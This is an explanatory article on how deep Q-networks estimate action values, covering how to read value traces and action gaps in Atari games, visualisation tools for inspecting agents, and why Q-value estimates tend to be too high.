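# Inspecting the value estimates and state embeddings of deep Q-networks

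## What a deep Q-network computes

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each available action will lead to. An agent that uses one takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such networks on 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). The networks received the screen image, the score and almost no other information. They beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the games and reached more than three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29.

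An agent's score shows how well it plays but very little about how it does so. The same paper also includes a plot of the network's estimates during play and a map of its internal representation of the game, made with a technique called t-SNE. Readers need some vocabulary to interpret either one.

### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state s, and picks an action a. It then receives a number, the reward r. In an Atari game, the state is the content of recent screens, the actions are joystick and button positions, and the reward is the change in score. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

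Training pushes the agent towards a large return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a reward 1/(1 − γ) steps away keeps about 1/e, or 37 percent, of its weight. With γ = 0.99, that distance is 100 steps. The Atari agent chooses an action on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, so 100 steps last less than seven seconds. A reward half a minute away keeps about 1 percent of its weight.

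How good a state is depends on what the agent will do next, so every value belongs to a policy. For a policy π, the state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π, where "expected" means averaged over chance. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The highest action value that any policy can achieve has its own symbol, Q∗(s,a), and it obeys the Bellman optimality equation. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. In symbols,

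Q∗(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q∗(s′,a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, a′ runs over the actions available there, and E averages over whatever the environment may do. An agent that had Q∗ would not need to look ahead at all. It could take the action with the largest Q∗ in each state and play optimally.

A deep Q-network approximates Q∗. Its output Q(s,a), called a Q-value, estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and then always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The network's state value V(s) is the largest Q-value in state s.

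### Three states by hand

Suppose a game has three states, numbered 1 to 3, and a discount factor γ of 0.9. In each state the agent can quit, which ends the game with a reward of 1, or go on. Going on from state 1 or 2 gives no reward and moves the agent to the next state. Going on from state 3 ends the game with a reward of 2.

We calculate the values backwards, starting from state 3. Either action ends the episode there, so going on is worth 2, quitting is worth 1, and V(3) = 2. Going on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in state 2 and 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 in state 1, more than quitting in both cases. The best policy is therefore to go on in every state, and the state value rises from 1.62 to 1.8 to 2 before any reward has arrived.

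With γ = 0.6, the game has a different solution, even though its rewards and layout are the same. Continuing is now worth 1.2 in state 2 but only 0.72 in state 1, so an agent that starts in state 1 does best to quit immediately.

A learning program can reach these numbers from a blank start if it applies the Bellman equation over and over, using its current estimates on the right-hand side. From the first pass onwards quitting is worth 1 in every state. The estimates for going on (γ = 0.9) take longer:

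| Pass | Go on from state 1 | Go on from state 2 | Go on from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Third | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 |

The influence of the final reward moves back one state per pass. After the second pass, the estimate for going on from state 1 is 0.9, below the 1 for quitting, so an agent that acted on it would wrongly quit. Each estimate is computed from other estimates, so an error in one state spreads to the states before it.

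This procedure needs a separate table entry for every state and action. Atari games have far too many distinct screens for that, and updating the entry for one screen would not improve the estimates for similar screens. A deep Q-network therefore replaces the table with a neural network.

### From the screen to the Q-values

An Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues first merge each frame with the one before it, because some objects appear only in every other frame. They then shrink the result to an 84 by 84 image of brightness values and stack the four most recent images. The stack usually shows which way a ball is moving, which a single image cannot. The network receives only this stack, so in practice the stack is the state, and anything that left the screen earlier cannot affect the Q-values.

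Three convolutional layers process the stack. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which move four pixels at a time. The second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 with a step of two, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 with a step of one. The third layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers at each position. A fully connected layer of 512 units follows, and each unit computes a weighted sum of all 3,136 numbers. The units in all four layers are rectifiers, which leave a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The final layer has one linear output for each valid action, and the number of valid actions ranges from 4 to 18 depending on the game.

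A deep Q-network computes the Q-values of all actions in a single forward pass, which makes it easy to compare the estimated values of the action the agent takes and the alternatives. Some earlier designs took the action as an input and needed a separate forward pass for each one.

The 512 activations of the last hidden layer are the embedding of the state, written φ(s). Since the output layer is linear, each Q-value has a simple form:

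Q(s,a) = w_a · φ(s) + b_a

Here w_a is a list of 512 learned weights for action a, b_a is a learned number, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The outputs depend on the screen only through φ(s), so two states with the same embedding have the same Q-values. If the embeddings are nearly the same, the Q-values are too, unless the weights are large.

States with the same Q-values can have very different embeddings. The 18 Q-values depend on at most 18 directions in the 512-dimensional embedding space, so embeddings can differ widely along the remaining 494 without changing any Q-value. A plot of the embeddings can therefore show differences that don't affect the agent's choice at that moment.

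### Training

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, until the two sides of the Bellman equation roughly agree on the states the agent meets. Each step of play yields a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. From one such record the algorithm computes a target,

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′; θ⁻),

or just y = r if the episode, one run of the game, ended there. It then changes θ so as to shrink the squared error (y − Q(s,a;θ))². The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights.

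Each training update directly corrects only the Q-value of the action the agent took. The other Q-values in that state shift as a side effect, and they depend on how often the agent has tried those actions in similar states. In games with several lives, training treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode. The target then contains no later rewards, so the Q-values leave out any points the agent would score after losing a life.

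Without safeguards, the procedure tends to oscillate or diverge. Successive screens are nearly alike, and the network's current behaviour determines which screens appear. If moving left has the highest estimated value, most of the new data comes from the left-hand side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore keep the most recent million frames of experience in a replay memory and train on random batches of 32 records from it, which mixes old play with new. The network also produces its own targets, so a change that raises Q(s,a) often raises the estimates for the next state too, and with them the target. To reduce this feedback, the team computes the targets with a target network, a copy with weights θ⁻ that stays frozen for a fixed number of updates and then takes the current weights. Performance fell when they switched off the replay memory or the target network.

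The agent also has to try actions that look inferior, because otherwise it might never correct an estimate that is too low. It therefore follows an ε-greedy policy, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Training lasted 50 million frames, about 38 days of game time. Over the first million frames ε fell from 1 to 0.1, where it stayed for the rest of training. In the tests ε was 0.05, or about one random action every 1.3 seconds. The Q-values don't account for these random actions, since the training target always uses the highest Q-value in the next state. Even perfect Q-values would therefore differ somewhat from the returns measured in test play.

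Scores in Atari games range from single points to thousands, and the team wanted the same settings to work for every game. During training they therefore set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1, so the Q-values count scoring events rather than points. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, this change would reduce the final reward from 2 to 1 and make quitting the best move in states 1 and 2.

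### What an inspector can record

At every step of play, an inspector can save the Q-values, the embedding, the screen, the action and the reward. But the network has no output that lists the events behind a Q-value. DQN is "model-free", meaning that it learns from experience without building an explicit model of the rewards or of how one state leads to another. It combines everything it has learned about an action's future into one number. A Q-value of 3 may stand for three bricks that the ball will hit soon, or for more bricks that it will hit later.

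The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, so only the order of the Q-values affects its behaviour. Adding 5 to every b_a would make all the Q-values wrong, but the agent would play exactly as before. Good play is therefore evidence that the network ranks actions well, and weaker evidence that its Q-values are accurate.

An actor-critic agent has a policy network, the actor, which chooses the actions, and a value network, the critic, which estimates returns. In the usual arrangement, as Anzalone describes it, the critic learns to predict the returns that the actor obtains, and its prediction serves as a baseline. Training makes an action more probable if the outcome was better than the baseline and less probable if it was worse. The critic estimates V^π, the average return under the actor's current policy, whereas a DQN's V(s) refers to the best-rated action. After training, one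 could delete the critic without changing how the agent plays, but a DQN agent needs its value network to choose actions.

The critic may even have information that the actor lacks. In mathematics experiments with language models, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gave the critic the reference answer and a solution, but hid both from the model solving the problem. A plot of that critic's estimates would show how promising an attempt looks to someone who knows the answer.

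Value-based agents such as DQN remain in use where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) calls them a natural fit for scheduling and similar decisions in radio networks, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) found many studies that rely mainly on DQN. The commercial deployments that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts as confirmed include DQN-style agents that decide whether to send Facebook notifications, bid for advertising at Alibaba and set prices on its Tmall marketplace, though the papers behind these cases date from 2018 and 2019. Language models are mostly trained with other methods. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a critic, or value network. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely gave up critics after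 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt; critics have lately attracted some new interest. *S³-R1* (2026) names DAPO, RLOO and GSPO as further methods without a value network. A model trained with these methods has no learned value function to plot, so findings about Q-values do not carry over to it directly.

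## Reading value estimates along a game

A value trace is a plot of a network's value estimates over one episode. To record one, an inspector stops training, lets the agent play and saves every Q-value at each decision. A plot of the state value V(s) alone shows how much reward the network predicts from each step onward, while a plot of all the Q-values also shows how much the choice of action matters. To interpret either plot, the inspector needs the screens and rewards from the same steps and a record of which actions were random.

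### Why the value climbs and then drops

Suppose only one reward remains in the game, and it is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is 0.366 when the reward is 100 decisions away (about seven seconds at 15 decisions a second), 0.904 when it is 10 away, and 1 at the decision that collects it. The trace climbs slowly over those seven seconds, then falls to zero once the reward is collected.

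In most games more rewards follow, so the value falls only part of the way. The Bellman equation gives the size of each movement. If the agent takes its best-rated action, the estimates are correct and nothing unpredictable happens, then

V(next state) = (V(current state) − r) / γ.

A value of 17 therefore rises by 0.17 at each decision without a reward and falls by 0.84 at a reward of 1, so a plot of the values over time has a sawtooth shape.

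Any other change in the estimate needs another explanation. A sudden jump may mean that something new appeared on the screen, that the agent took a random action, or that the estimate before or after the jump is wrong. A flat line through a long stretch without rewards is also suspicious, because it implies that the next reward is not getting any closer.

### Traces from Seaquest, Pong and Breakout

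*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) shows the value estimates of an earlier, smaller version of the network over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen. The agent fires a torpedo, and the value peaks just before the torpedo hits. Once the enemy has disappeared, the value returns to roughly its starting level.

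The jump looks like a response to new information, since the network's input contains only recent screens and the enemy had not appeared on them. The height of the peak above the starting level is roughly the value the network assigns to that enemy, and the starting level is the value it predicts from everything else.

In their 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues plotted the Q-value of each action during a game of Pong. At first the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle, and all the actions have values near 0.7. As the agent starts to move the paddle up towards the ball, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" falls to −0.9. After the agent hits the ball, the values keep rising until the ball reaches the opponent's edge of the screen, when they are all close to the coming reward of 1.

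Because a Q-value assumes best-rated actions after the first, −0.9 means that even a single press of "down", lasting a fifteenth of a second, is predicted to lose the point. That may be true if the paddle has only just enough time to reach the ball. It may also be an error, since a trained agent rarely presses "down" in such a position, which leaves few chances to correct the estimate. An inspector could test this by restoring the saved game, pressing "down" once, and letting the agent carry on.

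The Breakout trace shows only V(s). While the agent clears the lowest bricks, the value is about 17, with a small peak for each brick. It rises to about 21 just before the ball breaks through to the top of the wall. Once the ball is through, the value passes 23. The ball then bounces along the upper part of the wall and clears many bricks without the agent's help.

### From a value to a reward rate

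A value of 17 is hard to picture, but it converts easily into a pace of scoring. If the agent earns a steady r per decision forever, its value is

V = r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of r per decision gives a value of 100r, so a value of 17 corresponds to 0.17 rewards per decision. Since training counted every brick as 1, this is about one brick every six decisions, or two and a half bricks a second. The value of 23 after the breakthrough corresponds to one brick every 4.3 decisions. The rise from 17 to 23 must therefore reflect bricks breaking sooner or in greater numbers, not the extra points for upper rows in the game.

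Two and a half bricks a second is a demanding pace for the early phase, when the ball has to come back to the paddle between hits. But the formula gives a weighted average over the future, and the agent may be scoring more slowly now and faster later. Suppose it clears one brick every ten decisions for the next four seconds and then breaks through to a state worth 23. The value now is

0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) / 0.01 + 0.99⁶⁰ × 23 ≈ 17.1.

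With these invented numbers, the trace would start at 17, pass 21 about a second before the breakthrough and then reach 23, much like the published trace. In general, if the estimates are right, the value rises whenever the agent receives less than (1 − γ)V in reward per decision, because larger rewards are getting closer. The starting value of 17 is therefore consistent with a network that has learned to predict the tunnel's rewards several seconds ahead, but also with one that overestimates, a known tendency of deep Q-networks. Comparing the estimates with the rewards that followed would help distinguish these explanations.

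### The action gap

In the Pong trace, the moment when the values of "up" and "down" diverge is more informative about the agent's play than the long stretch in which all the values agree. An inspector with hours of recordings can search for such moments automatically. The simplest measure is the action gap, the difference between the highest and the second-highest Q-value in a state. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses it to pick clips of Pac-Man agents.

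The action gap fails when two actions do the same thing. In Pong, "up" moves the paddle in the same way with or without the fire button, so the gap can be close to zero even when "down" would lose the point. Other researchers compare the best action with the worst one, or with the average of all actions. The three measures can rank the same states differently, as two invented states with four actions each show:

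| Measure | Q-values 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, −0.9 | Q-values 0.7, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus second-best (action gap) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Best minus worst | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Best minus average | 0.41 | 0.6 |

In the first state the agent has one mistake to avoid, and in the second it has one good move to find.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the best-minus-worst measure to choose clips for short video summaries of an agent's play. The algorithm runs 50 simulated games and keeps the five moments that score highest on this measure, each in a clip of 40 consecutive states. To keep near-identical scenes from filling the summary, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the higher-scoring one.

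To test the summaries, they trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which averaged about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points. The agents computed Q-values as weighted sums of seven game features, so they were not deep Q-networks. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and chose which agent they would want to play for them. They received a small bonus for picking the better agent.

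In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only in the comparison of the 400-episode agent with the 2,000-episode one. This advantage was clearer in a second experiment, with 48 people, where the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had chosen correctly. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

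Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used the best-minus-average measure. They call a state critical if this difference exceeds a threshold, meaning that a random action would do much worse than the best one. They trained two driving policies with an actor-critic method. One crashed about every 700 steps, while the other crashed about every 640 and also failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw each policy either in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute recording, and then said how likely they would be to take over the wheel in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states said they would be significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy. They also rated that policy as less trustworthy, but the difference was not significant.

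In an earlier experiment by the same team, 72 people saw hand-made examples from Pong. Participants lost trust when they saw the agent take a wrong action in a critical state, but they did not lose significantly more trust when a critical state was missing from the examples. This points to a weakness, since a missing state may be the most serious warning. If a network has never learned that a red light matters, its Q-values there will be nearly equal, and a search for large differences will miss it. Amir and Amir make a similar point about poorly trained agents and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. They also warn that the worst action means little in games with many actions, since a competent agent would never consider it.

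Small differences between Q-values can also hide important behaviour, because a Q-value accounts for only one deviation from best play. A wrong move that only delays everything by one decision lowers the value by 1 percent, even though a hundred such moves in a row might lose the game. Digging a tunnel in Breakout takes many separate returns of the ball, so the tunnel's full advantage may not appear in the gap between the actions' Q-values at any single decision.

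*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found something similar in a small version of Pac-Man. The best-minus-worst measure picked out positions right beside the food, where eating and turning away have very different values but a player needs little guidance. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also argues for choosing clips by more than value differences, so that people learn about an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline in a user study.

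Researchers can also create decisive states instead of waiting for them to occur in play. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) generates Atari screens that maximize the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. In the diving game Name This Game, the method produced a scene near the pipe that refills the player's air. In Kung-Fu Master, it produced one with enemies closing in from both sides and the player's health low. Both scenes make sense as decisive moments to a human player, which is some evidence that the network's large gaps occur in reasonable states.

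### Lining up many episodes

A single trace is an example that somebody chose, so finding out whether a pattern is typical requires comparing many episodes. Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019) built a visual tool for this, *DQNViz*. A related patent application by Gou, Yang and Zhang (2019), *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning*, describes such a system in detail. The system records the action, the reward, the screen, the remaining lives, whether the game ended, whether the action was random, the Q-value and its training target at every test step.

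For Breakout, the main view shows the paddle's position as a curve over time. Colours mark the actions, and bars behind the curve mark rewards, random actions and lost lives. The user can click on a point to watch the matching video, and can add the Q-value and its target as shaded areas behind the curve. The target combines the reward with the estimated value one step later, so the user can find jumps like those in the Seaquest trace by looking for places where the two areas differ.

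The tool also searches the sequences of actions and rewards for patterns. "Hesitating" is at least five switches back and forth between left and right. "Digging" is a series of hits that moves up through the rows of bricks, and "bouncing" is at least five hits in a row on the top two rows. Counting these patterns during training can show when the agent learned a strategy. But the user has to define each pattern first, and the counts don't show whether the Q-values rose before the pattern appeared.

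The case study turned up a problem with random actions. Some broke off a deliberate move and cost the agent a life, while others freed it from a loop in which it repeated the same movements. Wang and colleagues then replaced the fixed rate of random actions with a rule based on detected patterns. Averaged over ten runs of 25,000 steps each, the results were:

| When the agent acts randomly | Total reward | Random actions | Episodes |
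|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 4,199 | 1,269 | 16.6 |
| 2% of the time | 3,781 | 492 | 9.9 |
| According to the pattern rule | 4,899 | 503 | 11.4 |

The agent earned 30 percent more under the pattern rule than under the 2 percent rate, with almost the same number of random actions, so the timing of those actions mattered. This is better evidence than the recordings alone, because the team changed the agent's actions and measured the effect.

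DQNViz suits Breakout particularly well, since the paddle moves along a line and the game has only four actions. Saldanha (2019), in *ReLVis*, criticises this narrow scope and offers a tool for comparing the strategies that different training choices produce. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), in *VISITOR*, link a plot of rewards and other measures over time to a map of the states, so a user can go from a peak in the plot to the situation behind it. Eight reinforcement learning experts tried the tool in three environments and found it useful for spotting interesting states and comparing agents. This is weaker evidence than that from the Pac-Man experiments, where the researchers knew which agent was better and could check people's answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover agents with a memory, whose estimates can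 depend on things that left the screen long ago.

Other tools show the values of all the actions. *Why? Why not? When?* (2021) draws each state along a run with a row of small rectangles, one per action, coloured by Q-value. In *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, Groß, Klauck and colleagues draw a small star-like symbol for each position and speed of a simulated car, with the Q-values arranged by direction of acceleration. The rewards in their task lay between −100 and 100, and the Q-values should too, but some of the network's estimates fell below −1,500. By default their tool cuts off the display at ±100, which makes the picture easier to read but hides estimates that cannot be right.

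### The same value from different events

A trace shows when the network predicts reward, but not the event predicted to produce it. In Pong, a value of 0.7 could mean that the agent will certainly win a point in 35 decisions, or that it has a 93 percent chance of winning and a 7 percent chance of losing a rally that ends in 20 decisions. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) calls this value ambiguity and gives the example of a simulated taxi whose two best actions led to different but equally good routes.

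Mnih and colleagues interpret the rise in estimated value from 17 to 21 in Breakout as anticipation of the breakthrough, which fits both the screens and the arithmetic. But the estimate might depend on the gap in the wall and the path of the ball, or on some other feature of the screen that usually comes before fast scoring. To narrow this down, one could fill the gap with bricks, leave the rest of the screen unchanged and see whether the value falls. One could also train a network that splits its estimate by the source or timing of the reward.

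## How accurate the value estimates are

If a value estimate of 17 in Breakout is accurate, the agent will go on to collect a discounted return of about 17, which corresponds to one brick every six decisions. An inspector can check this by letting the agent keep playing and adding up the discounted rewards. Researchers who have done this with deep Q-networks have mostly found that the estimates are too high.

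### Why the maximum is biased upward

The training target contains the largest Q-value of the next state, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 in three of the four equally likely combinations and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5, although each estimate is right on average and the true maximum is 0.

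The bias usually grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that for m equally good actions, with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. This is 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for 18. The bias is largest in states where the actions have similar values, and it disappears if one action is far enough ahead. For example, with true values of 0 and 3 and errors of ±1, the second action always has the higher estimate, and the expected maximum is exactly 3.

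Overestimation can also occur without random noise. In a small demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of ten actions to exact true values, leaving out different states for each action. In any given state, all ten actions had the same true value, which was never above 2. The maximum of the ten curves was too high by 0.47 on average, and by 3.35 with more flexible curves, which matched the known points but swung widely between them.

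The excess spreads during training because each state's estimate enters the target for the state before it. If the maximum adds an excess b at every decision and nothing corrects it, the total excess B settles where B = γ(B + b), so B = 99b for γ = 0.99. An excess of 0.05 per decision would raise the value estimates by about 5.

The training error can be small even when the Q-values are far too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every Q-value is 10 too high, the targets are 9.9 too high (except at the end of an episode), so the overestimate changes the difference between them by only 0.1. A display that compares Q-values with their targets, like the one in DQNViz, would show almost none of the error.

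### Predictions and returns in Atari games

To measure the bias, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on 49 Atari games. At regular intervals, they let the agent play for 125,000 decisions and averaged its value estimates for the states it saw. After training, they ran the best version of each agent and averaged the discounted returns it collected from the states it visited. Without bias, the final estimates would match these returns.

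DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by varying amounts. The paper plots six of them. In Alien, Space Invaders, Time Pilot and Zaxxon, the estimates ended well above the returns. In Wizard of Wor and Asterix, they grew so large that the plots need a logarithmic scale, and the agent's score fell as the estimates rose. Breakout was one of the 49 games, but the paper doesn't plot it, so the estimate of 17 in the published trace is probably too high by an unknown amount.

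The team's remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it:

y = r + γ Q(s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′,a′; θ); θ⁻)

Here "argmax" means the action with the largest Q-value. The current network selects that action, and the target network estimates its value. In the two-action example, using a second, independent set of estimates to value the chosen action would reduce the average error from 0.5 to 0.

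In the Atari games, Double DQN's estimates came much closer to the returns. Scores mostly improved too. In the table, 0 percent is the score of random play and 100 percent that of a human tester:

| | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 49 games | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% |
| Asterix | 70% | 180% |
| Breakout | 1,327% | 1,240% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% |

Only the target differed between the two agents, so the gains are good evidence that overestimation hurt play. Scores fell in Breakout and Centipede, so more accurate values don't guarantee a better score.

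Double DQN did not remove the overestimation bias. The target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, tested Double DQN on 57 games and found overestimation in every one except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. Their method trains two Q-functions on different batches of experience, and each supplies the values for the other's targets. In the main version, the two Q-functions share all hidden layers. This version overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored higher in 47. Its average score, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of runs, was 31 percent higher.

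Using two entirely separate networks reduced the bias further and often turned it into underestimation, but the gain in score fell to 23 percent. Some other methods tend to underestimate by design, such as one Rawat describes that puts the smaller of two estimates into the target. An inspector therefore needs to know the training method before guessing the direction of the error.

Value estimates can become less accurate when the task changes during training. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) used a version of MountainCar, in which a car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. DQN drastically overestimated the values of states around the goal. Double DQN reduced the overestimation, and a network whose hidden units had bounded outputs avoided it.

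### The level and the ranking

An error that shifts all of a state's Q-values equally doesn't change the agent's choice, but a small error in a single Q-value can. In Seaquest, a network trained with Double DQN had an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, according to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). An error of 0.05 in one Q-value, or about 0.3 percent, could therefore reverse the order of the top two actions. Often this would matter very little, because the agent can correct most moves a fifteenth of a second later.

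When rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so any higher estimate must be wrong. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, counted the runs in which estimates passed this limit at any point in training, across 336 configurations and 57 games. This happened in 61 percent of runs without a target network, but in only about 10 percent with Double DQN's target. Estimates often grew beyond a million and then fell back below 100, so a plausible value at the end of training doesn't rule out earlier errors.

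Runs with impossible value estimates generally scored worse. But in some runs the agent played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, which suggests that the estimates still ranked actions roughly correctly. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver report that DQN played Pong optimally even though its value estimates were slightly too high.

Errors that differ between states or actions are more harmful than uniform ones. If the network overrates one state, training also raises the values of actions that lead there, and the agent may start to prefer them. *ADDQ* (2025) identifies local differences in overestimation as the problem to avoid. In *Relative Value Learning* (2026), Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling trained a critic to predict only the difference in value between two states. Combined with PPO, it was competitive with the standard critic on 49 Atari games, so good play doesn't require learning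 absolute values.

Overestimation can still be a useful warning sign. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared estimates with returns in simulated control tasks, using critics rather than Q-networks. Adding a planning step to one method increased its overestimation. It also lowered performance on every task except the one with the least overestimation. This is a correlation, and the planning step may have lowered performance in other ways.

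The conclusions a reader can safely draw from a value trace depend on which aspects of the estimates are accurate. A scoring rate calculated from V(s) depends on the level of the estimates. To conclude that the agent prefers "up" to "down", a reader needs only the ranking of the two action values to be correct, but to conclude how much the choice matters, they also need the size of the gap to be accurate.

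### Values in the wrong units

A Q-value can accurately predict the training reward and still look wrong to someone who knows the game. In Pacman, a dot is worth 1 point and a bonus box that appears briefly is worth 100, but training clips both rewards to 1. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) found in *Graying the black box* that the network gave lower values to states in which the box was visible.

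Clipping explains why the box adds so little, but it doesn't by itself explain why the values were lower, since an extra reward of 1 should not make a state worse. Those states may have differed in other ways, such as the number of dots left. Drawing the box into a saved screen and changing nothing else would isolate the box's effect. Zahavy and colleagues note that clipping also shrinks the bonus in Seaquest for bringing six divers to the surface.

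*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) trained Double DQN on unclipped rewards and rescaled the targets instead. The agent did at least as well as one trained with clipped rewards on 32 of 57 games. It did worse on some games because using unclipped rewards changed the learning problem.

Several later agents, including Agent57, also learn from unclipped rewards but compress the values with a function, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A value of 17 from such an agent means something different from a 17 in the Breakout trace, and an inspector would have to reverse the compression before comparing the agent's value with a return.

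### States with little or no training data

At the start of a game, the network doesn't yet have four screens to stack, so the standard procedure fills the gaps with blank images. Zahavy and colleagues found that the network represented these starting states separately from the rest and gave them wrong values. They suggest repeating the first real screen instead, though they did not test this.

The blank frames are gone after the first few decisions, so they affect only a fraction of a second of play. They matter more to anyone who uses the value at the start of a game to forecast the whole game. They may also explain an odd value at the beginning of a plotted trace.

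Unfamiliar situations later in the game can produce much larger errors. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied Amidar, a game where the player moves along a grid and earns reward the first time it covers each line segment. They built a copy of the game whose internal state they could change, and trained a Q-network with Double DQN and other improvements. They measured the value estimate error, which is the network's V(s) minus the return the agent obtained.

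In ordinary play the errors were small and roughly symmetric around zero. The team then put the agent into states it would not normally reach. Some came from human games, other agents' games, or 10 or 20 random actions. The team created others by editing the game before play began, for example by removing enemies, filling in a few segments or moving the player's starting position. The network overestimated the value of states in all of these conditions, and the larger the error, the less reward the agent earned.

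Filling in a single segment could cut the reward to a tenth, even though it brought the agent closer to completing the level. After the edits to the segments or the starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost before covering a single segment. In those cases, its embeddings were also unusually far from those of the training states.

Part of the gap between value and return comes from the agent's poor play. New agents that Witty and colleagues trained directly on the altered games earned 77 percent of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90 percent with random starting positions. The original network's high values may therefore have been a fair estimate of what a competent player could earn, but they were wrong as predictions of what this agent would earn. Training with 50 random actions at the start of each game nearly doubled the reward from human starts and in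 the edited games, which suggests that more varied experience helps.

### How to check a network

For the basic check, the inspector records the Q-value of each action the agent takes and the rewards that follow, then computes the returns backwards from the end of the game. Each return is the current reward plus 0.99 times the next return. The rewards need the same clipping as in training. If training treated a lost life as the end of an episode, the calculation must stop there too.

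Random actions should be rare, since the Q-values don't account for them. Nagarajan and colleagues use a rate of one in a thousand, rather than zero, because a fully predictable agent can get stuck. In Breakout, for example, it may never press the button that launches a new ball. When a game reaches their 30-minute limit, they use the last Q-value in place of the missing rewards. In such games, discounting reduces that Q-value's contribution to less than 0.005 for over 98 percent of the decisions.

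A single return is weak evidence of whether a value estimate is accurate. In Pong, for example, the agent can lose a point after a correct estimate of 0.7. Checking accuracy therefore requires averaging over many episodes, but one overall average can hide errors that cancel out. In Breakout, an overestimate of 3 before the agent opens a tunnel through the bricks could cancel an underestimate of 3 afterwards. Plotting the average prediction against the average return for each phase of the game would reveal both errors.

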